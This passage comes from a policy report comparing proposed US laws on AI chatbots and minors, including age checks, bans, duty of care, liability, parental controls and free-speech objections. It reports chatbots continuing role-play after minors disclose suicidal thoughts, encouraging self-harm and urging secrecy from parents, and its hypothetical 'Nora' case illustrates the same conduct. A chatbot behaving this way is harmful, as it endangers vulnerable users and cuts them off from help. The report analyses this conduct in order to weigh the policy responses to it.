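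Advocates of liability also argue that companies could have foreseen the injuries. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media testified that his organisation and Stanford Medicine had tested Meta's chatbot with accounts posing as 14-year-olds. Even when the testers made obvious references to suicide, the chatbot offered appropriate help in only about one in five conversations. Nonnecke (2026) argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that once research has tied design choices such as humanlike personas to risks for minors, courts will expect reasonable precautions. Tests published in 2025 make it hard for a company to claim that it could not have foreseen a death in 2026, but they are weak evidence of what Character.AI knew in February 2024.

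Companies have since added protections for teenagers, but supporters reply that a company can withdraw a voluntary measure whenever it slows growth. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The group also cites Common Sense Media's October 2026 review of ChatGPT for Teens, which rated it an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The review supports the complaint that voluntary measures are inadequate, but it also suggests that a law demanding more effort would not guarantee a safe product, since OpenAI tried to build a safer version and fell short.

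Hawley and Blumenthal reject leaving the problem to parents. The Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls and had kept her son off social media, yet he spent months on Character.AI without her knowing what messages he was receiving. A single case like hers shows that a careful family can miss the danger, but not how often parental controls fail.

A ban appeals most to supporters who think no companion chatbot is safe for a child, while liability appeals more to those who think companies could build a safer one but need a financial reason to do it. Dick Durbin, who fought the tobacco companies early in his career, told the hearing that if Congress put a price on the conduct, the conduct would change. Liability covers users of any age, including the adults a ban would not protect, but it usually pays only after someone has been hurt, whereas a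 ban can prevent injuries.

### The GUARD Act

Sen. Josh Hawley introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, in October 2025. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), he said chatbots use "fake empathy" on children and called for "bright-line rules". The Senate Judiciary Committee then replaced the bill's entire text. The version it reported on 11 May 2026, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), lists seven Republican and 13 Democratic sponsors.

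The reported bill defines an AI companion by how it behaves. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. It must also do at least one of the following:

- persistently suggest affection for the user, or engage in exchanges in which the user discloses emotions;
- keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

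A vampire character on Character.AI clearly qualifies as a companion. ChatGPT is harder to classify. It isn't acting as a companion when a boy asks it about chemistry, but it might meet the first test if it remembers his quarrels and comforts him every night. OpenAI would then have to verify that a user was an adult before letting ChatGPT behave that way. If courts read the definition more narrowly, the ban might not cover ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used.

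Everyone who uses a companion would need an account, and the company would have to verify that the account holder was an adult. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze all existing companion accounts until their owners passed the check, and they would have to repeat the check periodically. A company could rely on an identity document, on age information from a bank, app store or phone operating system that had checked such a document, or on any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether someone is an adult. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough. The company could collect only the data it needed for the check and could not sell or share it.

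Under the GUARD Act, anyone the age check identified as a minor would lose access to every AI companion the company offers the public. The ban makes no exception for parental consent and applies equally to a 17-year-old and a seven-year-old. Minors could still use chatbots that fall outside the definition of a companion, although Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) describes the bill more broadly, as a ban on chatbots interacting with anyone under 18.

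The disclosure rules cover all general-purpose chatbots and users of every age. A chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system, and could never claim to be human or present itself as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer. At the start and at regular intervals, it would have to tell users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a professional.

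The bill would create two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. A company would commit the first by offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. For both crimes, prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew what the chatbot did or recklessly disregarded it. The US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each breach of the age-check, disclosure or access rules, and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop a breach. The bill does not give families a right to sue.

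The committee narrowed much of the original bill while raising its penalties:

| Subject | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | Every covered chatbot | AI companions only |
| Test for a companion | What the chatbot's design encourages | How the chatbot behaves |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
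| Sexual content crime | Chatbot poses a risk of soliciting minors | Chatbot engages minors in sexual conduct or describes it to them erotically |
| Self-harm and violence crime | Users of any age | Minors only |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas and broad rulemaking | No subpoena clause, and narrower rulemaking |

The bill's original text would have required adults to prove their age even to ask a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet. The amended version would not, but much more now depends on which chatbots count as companions. The change to the self-harm crime is a loss for some of the families who have sued, because it no longer covers a chatbot that urged a 23-year-old to kill himself.

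Garcia, the Raines and hundreds of others nevertheless urged senators to pass the bill. In a letter that Axios obtained in April 2026, they contrasted the bill with proposals that place most of the burden on children and parents.

Some analysts who share the parents' concerns think the bill leaves too much out. Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, compares the bill with the lawsuits' allegations and finds that it would not require a company to test a chatbot before release, keep a safeguard it had already built, or do anything when a user mentions suicide. The bill would not have required OpenAI to act on the messages from Adam Raine that its systems allegedly flagged.

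### A duty of care

A duty of care could fill some of these gaps. Companies already owe a general duty under negligence law, but courts usually enforce it after an injury. Nonnecke, who directs policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to pass a specific duty for chatbots, as it did with safety obligations for cars and consumer products. A company would have to look for foreseeable risks to minors, take reasonable steps against them and keep watching for new ones. Before giving teenagers a memory feature, for example, it might test whether the feature makes long conversations about despair more dangerous, and fix or withhold it if so.

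Nonnecke cites two bills that contain such a duty: the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act and Marsha Blackburn's broader AI bill. Blumenthal and Blackburn have promoted the Kids Online Safety Act for years, and a committee approved it in August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a third proposal, which would combine a duty of care for AI firms with federal preemption, the displacement of state law (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

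Critics say a duty of care would hold back innovation. Nonnecke answers that the American car industry contributes $1.2 trillion a year to the economy after decades of safety rules, and that published crash ratings gave manufacturers a reason to compete on safety. The comparison shows that a regulated industry can thrive, but it is little help in estimating what a duty would cost chatbot companies. Cars also have standard crash tests, while even clinicians often disagree about how a chatbot should reply to a distressed user, so a company trying to be careful may not know what a court will later consider reasonable.

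Nonnecke sees this flexibility as a strength. Because the standard depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances, she thinks courts are unlikely to expect as much of a small start-up as of a large company. That reassures small companies, but it is in tension with her organisation's warning that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. A small app for romantic role-play may endanger more children than a large company's homework helper. The duty would protect those children only if courts gave more weight to the danger than to the company's size.

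### What a family would have to prove

Families can also sue under product liability law. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) argues that strong liability rules make companies consider safety throughout design, instead of waiting for something to go wrong. These suits are difficult because courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classing AI systems as products. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court, even over injuries that happened before the bill became law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The bill would also strike out contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a company's liability. Jane Doe testified that the terms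 Character.AI invoked against her capped its liability at $100.

A hypothetical case illustrates the main claims. Suppose that Nora, who is 15, spends four months talking to a character on a companion app that its maker rates for ages 12 and up. She tells the character several times that she wants to die. It replies affectionately, asks her not to worry her mother and continues the story. Nora attempts suicide, survives and spends six weeks in hospital. The company had built a version that stopped the role-play after such messages and showed a hotline number, but shelved it because users ended their sessions sooner.

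Her parents could first claim that the design was defective. Under the AI LEAD Act, they would normally need to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible when the company released the app and would have reduced a foreseeable risk, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*. The shelved version is almost ideal evidence, because without it the family would need experts to show that another design would have worked. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) warns that this can be difficult with a language model, because developers often cannot trace a reply to particular code. Families therefore have good reason to challenge features around the model, such as a missing age check or the lack of a way to end a dangerous conversation.

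The bill gives families two ways to show a defect without an alternative design. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, explains that a family could argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself, if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and this one did not result solely from other causes. This inference probably wouldn't help Nora much, because suicide attempts usually have several causes and often happen without a defective product.

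Her parents could also claim that the company failed to warn them. They would have to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, and that a reasonable warning would have reduced it. The age rating helps their claim because it indicated that the app was suitable, and they could testify that they would have deleted the app had they known how the characters responded to suicidal users. The company might point to a notice that everything the characters say is invented, but that notice does not mention that the story may continue when a child says she wants to die. The company might also argue that the danger was obvious. According to PolicyRisk, the AI LEAD Act restricts that defence by treating risks to users under 18 as likely not to be obvious.

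A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct. The parents would have to prove that the company owed Nora a duty, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused her injury. Emails about shelving the safer version to preserve session length would be strong evidence of carelessness. The design claim could succeed without those emails if the parents had other proof that a safer design was feasible.

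All three claims could still fail on causation. The parents would have to show that Nora would probably not have attempted suicide if the app had been safer or if they had received a proper warning. The company would point to her depression, diagnosed when she was 13, and to a break-up that week. Neither fact would automatically defeat the claims, since the chatbot need not have been the only cause. But the parents must also show a close enough legal connection between the defect and the injury, and courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act that breaks this connection, with some exceptions. Damages would be the simplest to prove, because the hospital stay and its cost are easy to document.

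### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Nora's parents would have much less to prove under the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law written for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's group Fairplay. It declares chatbots to be products and makes a company liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the company "exercised all reasonable care". The parents would still need to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, but they wouldn't need the shelved version or the emails. The bill's wording does not mention a defect either, so it appears to go further than ordinary product liability.

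Under the model bill, a company that knows or should know that a user is under 18 must disable any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of compulsive use, emotional dependence or a "covered harm", meaning death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that needs urgent treatment. The bill does not ban chatbots for minors or require everyone to prove their age. The state attorney general would write the detailed rules, and much would depend on them because the definition of dependence is broad. It includes relying on a chatbot as a primary source of emotional support, even if the user's life does not suffer, so it could cover a lonely 16-year-old who found the chatbot helpful.

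Several of the bill's protections also apply to adults. Chatbots would have to remind users every hour that they are not human, and companies could not sell conversations or use them to target advertising. On its face, the ban on sales would have blocked Character.AI's plan to auction its users' chats.

Legislators in seven states, including Arizona, Kansas and Vermont, introduced the model bill in the first half of 2026, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026). In July, Reps. Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a federal version. Foushee's office says the bill builds on the GUARD Act (*Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans' Privacy*, 2026). Its supporters range from the American Federation of Teachers to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

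The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would let individuals sue and would set minimum damages. A company that left a prohibited feature on for a minor would owe at least $50,000 on top of the actual loss. The minimum would rise to $100,000 if the child became dependent or used the chatbot compulsively, and to $250,000 for a covered harm. A court could multiply the award by up to five if the company acted knowingly. These minimums would matter most in cases of dependence, where families may have few medical bills to claim.

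### Testing, published results and threats

Nearly everyone in this camp wants companies to test chatbots for safety and publish the results. Garcia asked Congress to bar companies from releasing chatbots without proper testing and to make them disclose their own research. The federal People-First Chatbot Act would require monthly assessments and quarterly publication. It does not expressly require a test before release, so a new chatbot could reach children before its first assessment.

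Such rules would depend on good tests, but few existing tests cover long conversations. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to develop national evaluations of chatbot safety for minors. The group complains that current and proposed safeguards concentrate on age checks and parental controls and do little to make the underlying models safe (MacKenzie, *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST*). Common Sense Media wants outside researchers to be free to publish their findings. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), it asked for protection against retaliation and said companies often shared little when it assessed their products.

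Supporters disagree about what a company should do when a user seems about to hurt someone. Nhando says the GUARD Act has a serious gap because it does not require companies to alert parents or emergency services, and families affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting argue that OpenAI should have called the police. The People-First groups are more worried about police reading private conversations. Their model bill would require government bodies to get a wiretap warrant, which is harder to get than an ordinary search warrant, before compelling a company to hand over chats. A company could still choose to warn others about an adult's threats, but the bill would not require it to.

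## The case for parental controls and specific safeguards

Other senators would let minors keep using chatbots under their parents' supervision and with rules against specific dangers. In April 2026 two Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas and John Curtis of Utah, and two Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California, introduced the CHATBOT Act. Curtis and Schiff introduced the more detailed SAFE KIDS Act in June. In July Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a third bill, the CHAT Act 2.0. The Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, sent the CHATBOT Act to the full Senate on 5 August without opposition.

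Some supporters of the CHATBOT Act see supervision as a beginning. Schiff called the bill "a first step" when Senator Curtis's office announced it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists as supporters Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also wants a duty of care, and the American Federation of Teachers, which also backs the People-First bill.

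The large developers agree that minors should keep access, but many of them would rather decide the conditions themselves. A trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon opposes the CHATBOT Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The group argues that parents should guide their children with existing tools, and that the bill would replace parents' judgment with vague federal mandates.

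### Why supporters want minors to keep access

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument that chatbots help students learn. A student revising for a test can ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar concept, try a practice problem and check the answer, and many students have nobody at home who could help. The benefit depends largely on whether the chatbot teaches or just supplies answers. OpenAI's Study Mode asks guiding questions, and the company cites research showing that students remember more when they retrieve and explain material than when they reread it. It also reports "promising gains" from early evaluations, but this is modest evidence from a company about its own product.

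Chatbots can help children learn, which is a strong reason not to bar minors from all of them. It is a weaker reason to oppose the GUARD Act, which would bar minors only from companion chatbots. But a company unsure whether a court would classify its general assistant as a companion might block all minors to avoid a penalty.

Cruz and Curtis put more weight on parents' authority. A father might be happy for his 17-year-old to practise Spanish with a fictional barista, but not want his 13-year-old, who has depression, to talk to any character. The GUARD Act could overrule him about the older child, whereas the CHATBOT Act would leave both decisions to him. Parents usually know their child better than Congress does, but they may know much less about chatbots, and Cruz himself said the technology had left many of them "in the dark".

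Supporters of access also warn that a ban would push teenagers towards less careful apps. Nine-year-olds already get past age limits to use chatbots meant for teenagers. A 15-year-old turned away by a large company could find a role-play app run from abroad, with no crisis response and little fear of American regulators. But some teenagers would settle for whatever was easiest to reach, and a ban might protect them. Strict safeguards carry a similar risk, because a teenager who finds a supervised chatbot dull can switch to the same foreign app.

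Specific rules are also easier to obey and enforce than a general standard. A company, or a regulator with a test account, can check whether an app shows a break reminder every 90 minutes. Neither may know whether the company took reasonable care until a court decides. However, a company could follow every specific rule and still offer a dangerous chatbot, because a notice that a character is not human doesn't change what the character writes next. The three bills therefore add broader prohibitions, such as one on "creating emotional dependency", but these would be about as hard to interpret as a duty of care.

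Cruz's committee staff also had a legal reason for caution. They told Axios (*Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*) that they wanted a law that courts would not strike down under the First Amendment, as courts have done with many state laws on children's online safety.

### How the three bills compare

The table below draws on the text of three U.S. Senate bills from 2026: the *CHATBOT Act* as introduced, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (S. 4855), and the *CHAT Act 2.0*, which PolicyRisk lists as S. 5154.

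| Subject | CHATBOT Act | SAFE KIDS Act | CHAT Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Open-ended chatbots that are the main function of a site or app | Nearly all open-ended chatbots | Educational, companion and mental health chatbots |
| Establishing age | No age check, but companies must act on what they know or should know | Age estimation, with unverified users treated as children | User states age and date of birth |
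| Parents' permission | Family account for under-13s, consent for ages 13 to 17 | Not needed for ordinary use | Not needed, but the company must have a parent's contact details |
| Main prohibitions | Targeted advertising to minors | All advertising to minors, sexual content, encouraging self-harm, claiming to be sentient, urging secrecy from parents | Encouraging self-harm or violence, sex or romance with minors, posing as a licensed clinician |
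| What parents can see | Full conversations, through a family account | Which chatbots the child uses and for how long | Use of the chatbot, in unspecified detail |
| What parents can set | Time, memory, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages | Time, memory, use of data for training, and individual features | Limits on use |
| Enforcement | FTC, and state attorneys general for breaches of the account and consent rules | FTC | FTC and state attorneys general |

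As introduced, the CHATBOT Act gave parents controls but hardly limited what a chatbot could write. Before approving the bill, the Senate Commerce Committee added a requirement that companies make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts, according to Cruz's remarks in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify the parents of those with family accounts.

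The SAFE KIDS Act would reach the most chatbots. The CHATBOT Act's original definition would cover ChatGPT and Character.AI, but arguably not a Meta chatbot inside Instagram, because Instagram's main function is something else. The CHAT Act 2.0 sorts chatbots by purpose, which makes general assistants hard to classify. Its educational tier covers only chatbots that cannot offer companionship, while its companion tier covers those whose primary purpose is friendship or emotional interaction. ChatGPT can offer companionship, but that is not its primary purpose, so it might fall outside both tiers.

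The bills differ more on memory. The CHATBOT Act would let parents set how many messages a chatbot could keep in memory, or for how long, before deleting them. A low limit would reduce the long build-up of context that worries psychiatrists, but a chatbot used as a tutor would also soon forget which fractions the child found hard. Companies would have to offer several preset levels that balance safety against usefulness. The CHAT Act 2.0 would give parents no such choice for companion chatbots, which could keep no memory of earlier conversations with a minor except what the company needed to comply with the law. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which the Commerce Committee approved on the same day as the CHATBOT Act, would, according to Broadband Breakfast, limit memory to 30 days unless a parent agreed to more.

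The CHATBOT Act would give parents the most access to their children's conversations. A family account would give them the full record and tools for analysing it in bulk, even if the child is 17. The SAFE KIDS Act would show them only the name of each chatbot and the time spent with it. With that information, the Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe would have known that her son had spent months on Character.AI, but she would not have seen the messages. Full transcripts might have alerted her much sooner. They might also deter teenagers from asking about pregnancy, their sexuality or violence at home, particularly if they fear the parent who would read the transcripts.

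The same concern applies to crisis alerts. The SAFE KIDS Act would require a company to alert a linked parent when a child is at imminent risk of suicide, unless there is reason to think the alert would not be in the child's interest. The company would also have to tell children in advance that their parents might be alerted. The CHAT Act 2.0 has no such exception. It would require companion and mental health chatbots to refer a suicidal minor to the 988 crisis line, but bar them from providing "crisis counseling or de-escalation services" themselves. This would prevent a chatbot from acting as an untrained counsellor, but it could also lead a cautious company to have its chatbot give the number and little else, when a few calm sentences might keep the child talking until help arrived.

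Only the SAFE KIDS Act would require a company to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot to children. The company would repeat the assessment every year and before any major update, and pay for an annual independent audit using test accounts. Auditors could not have taken money from a chatbot company in the previous three years. *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (Office of Senator Husted, 2026) lists "pre-deployment risk assessments" among the CHAT Act 2.0's provisions, but the bill's text contains only a continuing monitoring programme for mental health chatbots.

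The SAFE KIDS Act also has the most explicit penalties. The FTC could seek $1,000 per user for each missing safeguard, so one missing safeguard affecting 100,000 children could cost $100 million. Wilful violations of the rules on sexual exploitation would cost $10,000 per user. None of the three bills gives families a new right to sue, although under the SAFE KIDS Act's terms, complying with it is no defence to a claim under another law.

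The three bills mostly protect minors, but the CHAT Act 2.0 would also require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from encouraging suicide or violence, whatever the user's age. If any of the bills has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the companies have done themselves

OpenAI has already introduced many of the measures in these bills. It launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, reduce sensitive content and turn off memory, voice or image generation. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI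 contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It excludes fiction, gaming and general anger from these alerts.

Age prediction followed on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a separate model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the account's age, the hours the person is active and the age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections, which restrict graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and material promoting unhealthy dieting. An adult misclassified as a teenager can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

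On 18 August 2026 OpenAI combined these measures in ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically to users who give an age from 13 to 17 or whom the model judges to be under 18. The chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage dependence or imply that it has feelings. If a teenager seems to want a finished assignment, it suggests working through the problem in Study Mode instead. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that it suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. The CHAT Act 2.0 would require companion chatbots to suggest a break at least every 90 minutes. This requirement would extend roughly what OpenAI already does to smaller companies and prevent companies from dropping it.

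On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats by 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then. It also introduced its own age estimation, backed by outside identity checks. No federal law would prevent the app's new owner from lifting the ban.

In October 2025 Meta said parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026 it announced that it was suspending teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version, though they could still use its general assistant. Google began letting children under 13 use Gemini in 2025 through Family Link, its parental control service, where parents can turn the chatbot off. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18 and closes accounts that it finds belong to minors.

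### Inattentive parents and false ages

The strongest objection to this approach is that it relies on parents being attentive and children being honest about their age. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) explains that parents have to invite their child to link accounts before they can use OpenAI's controls. They must therefore know that the controls exist and that their child uses ChatGPT. Parents who are ill, overworked or estranged from their children are less likely to do this, and their children may most need to confide in a chatbot. Children can also give a false birthday, which would satisfy the CHAT Act 2.0, and the CHATBOT Act expressly does not require companies to verify ages.

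Supporters can reply that good defaults protect children even when parents do nothing. ChatGPT for Teens applies its content rules without a linked parent. Under the CHATBOT Act, a teenager whose parent consented but did not open a family account would have the most protective settings and could not change them. Age estimation also makes entering a false birthday less effective. The SAFE KIDS Act would require age estimation, and a company with conflicting information about a user's age would have to use the lower age.

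This reply works better for content rules than for crisis alerts, because a company cannot alert a parent it has no way to reach. Both the SAFE KIDS Act and the amended CHATBOT Act require alerts only when a parent is connected to the child's account. The CHAT Act 2.0 would require a parent's contact details for every minor, but it does not require the company to check them, so a 14-year-old could enter a second email address of his own.

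TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) counts age estimation among the product's remaining weaknesses, and OpenAI gave no error rates when it announced the system. A new account has little past behaviour from which to estimate age. Treating uncertain cases as teenagers reduces that problem but inconveniences some adults.

The consent rule in the CHATBOT Act would also prevent a teenager from opening an account if a parent ignored the request. For that teenager, the bill would work like a ban covering homework help as well as companions. The easiest way around it would be to claim to be 18. The official report on how many parents use family accounts and how well the controls work could arrive as late as three years after the bill became law, so Congress would not soon learn how often teenagers did this.

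## The case against age checks, bans and broad mandates

On 5 August 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, urged the Senate Commerce Committee to reject the CHATBOT Act, which the committee approved that day. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the committee's leaders, argued that this bill and three others would endanger the privacy and safety of all internet users. Think tanks, free speech groups and the technology industry have raised similar objections to the GUARD Act and to state laws. They generally accept that children need protection online, but they think many of the proposed laws would do more harm than good.

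Some of these opponents have a financial interest. NetChoice, a trade association that often sues states over their social media laws, includes Google and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Social Media Health Label Law Hit by NetChoice Suit* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has received money from large technology companies. EFF describes itself as member-supported and reports more than 32,000 members. None of these organisations is run by young people, the group the bills would restrict most.

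### Rare tragedies and rules for everyone

Ambrose's ITIF report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children. NetChoice, a trade association, made the same point in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenged a Nebraska social media law, citing earlier alarm over books, films, television, rock music, video games and the internet. On this view, chatbots are the subject of a moral panic, in which a few shocking cases convince the public that a common activity is dangerous and legislators restrict it before anyone has measured the danger.

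California banned the sale of violent video games to minors in 2005, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011. The state's studies showed at best a correlation between violent entertainment and small effects on children's behaviour, which the Court did not accept as proof of harm.

The known chatbot cases are also few compared with the number of users, so a rule that covers every user will mostly affect people who were never in danger. The coordinated proceedings against OpenAI in California contain a few dozen suits, while more than 100 million American adults use ChatGPT.

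However, the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people have been injured. A family has to find the chats, connect them with what happened and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Someone who has merely become isolated is unlikely to sue. Governments also regulate rare harms when they are severe and cheap to prevent. For example, every household gets child-resistant caps on its pill bottles, though few children would swallow the pills.

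Earlier panics show that public alarm is weak evidence of danger, but they don't show that chatbots are safe, and some past alarms, such as the one about tobacco, were justified. A chatbot also differs from a rock album because it answers the individual child, and it may continue a story after she writes that she wants to die. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and shootings "establish a clear need" for effective rules. The moral-panic argument is therefore strongest against measures that burden everyone, such as identity checks, and much weaker against a rule on how chatbots respond to suicidal children, because most users would never notice such a rule.

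### What age checks cost in privacy

A company cannot identify which users are minors without checking adults' ages too. EFF compares an online check with a bouncer, who looks at a customer's ID and hands it back. An online service may keep a copy, which someone can later steal. The group points to several breaches at age-verification providers. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from an outside customer service firm. Some of those users had sent the photos to settle disputes about their age.

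The stakes may be higher with chatbots, because people tell them things they would not post on a social network. A woman who wants to ask about leaving a violent husband may decide not to if she has just photographed her driving licence for the same company. For other people, an age check could work as a ban because they could not pass it. *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), an EFF article reprinted by Techdirt, notes that millions of Americans have no current government ID or no account at a major bank.

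Some of these criticisms are out of date. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* describes the original bill, which would have made every American chatbot user verify their identity. The amended version requires checks only for AI companions and lets companies rely on evidence other than an identity document. If a phone confirms to an app only that its owner is an adult, this reveals much less than a picture of a passport would.

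EFF acknowledges that the amended bill is narrower, but objects that the age-check methods it permits still depend on the user's real identity. It also thinks the bill's definition of a companion could cover a customer service chatbot that responds sympathetically to a frustrated caller. It warns that small developers may block young users rather than risk the bill's penalties.

Laws that leave the method open create the same uncertainty. NetChoice sued Vermont in November 2026 over a law that requires "proportionate" age assurance from websites that minors are likely to use. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports the association's complaint that the rules don't clearly define the term or protect a company that chooses one method over another. NetChoice argues that companies would respond by collecting sensitive information from everyone.

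EFF also objects to the CHATBOT Act because it would require companies to store teenagers' full conversations for parents to read. EFF expects these records to attract hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil suits. It also objects to requiring parental consent for a 17-year-old, who needs no permission to borrow a library book or read Wikipedia.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is evidence for both sides of this dispute. The company had kept minors' chats without a law like the CHATBOT Act, so the Act would not create the problem. But the planned auction showed how easily intimate records can be put up for sale, and a legal duty to give parents a full record would make it harder for a cautious company to delete old chats. EFF would prefer a privacy law that protects people of every age. It approves of the Youth AI Privacy Act's limits on using children's chats for training and profiling,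 but wants them to cover adults too.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to control speech, and it also protects people who want to read or hear that speech. It can limit private lawsuits too, because the threat of damages can silence a speaker as effectively as a fine. Minors have these rights, although the government may keep some material from them that adults can see. When a law restricts speech because of its content or viewpoint, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Many laws fail this test. If a chatbot's replies were not speech, legislators could regulate them much as they regulate car brakes.

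The argument concerns the rights of the company and the user, and nobody in this dispute claims that a chatbot has rights of its own. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train a model, and that users make their own when they steer the conversation. On FIRE's account, putting words together into an intelligible message is speech, whether the developer or the user counts as the speaker. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in another brief that, without free speech protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

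The opposing view is that speech requires a speaker who intends to express something. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court in Megan Garcia's case that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. Garcia made a similar argument, citing a 1989 Supreme Court decision on flag burning that looked for an intent to convey a particular message. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Character.AI replied that its characters produce "pure speech", so the court did not need to look for intent.

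Judge Anne Conway's ruling in May 2025 left most of this open. She declined to treat the output as speech at that stage, and faulted Character.AI for listing similar media, such as video games, without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. Courthouse News reported that she said large language models are not speech, but the words it quotes from her order don't go that far. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, she also ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". She allowed the product liability claims to continue if they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, and not from the ideas its characters expressed.

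Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, attacks both main parts of the decision. He thinks strings of words are obviously speech, so the only real question is whose speech they are. He also calls the line between an app's design and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. This second objection is persuasive for some features, since a claim that a character should have stopped flirting is about what the character wrote. But a court can consider whether the app lets users report a dangerous character without judging any idea the character expressed.

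FIRE asked for an immediate appeal, but Garcia's settlement ended the case before a higher court answered the question. OpenAI now faces the same dispute in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, Tiru Chabba's widow told a federal court that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

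### How courts have treated earlier child-safety laws

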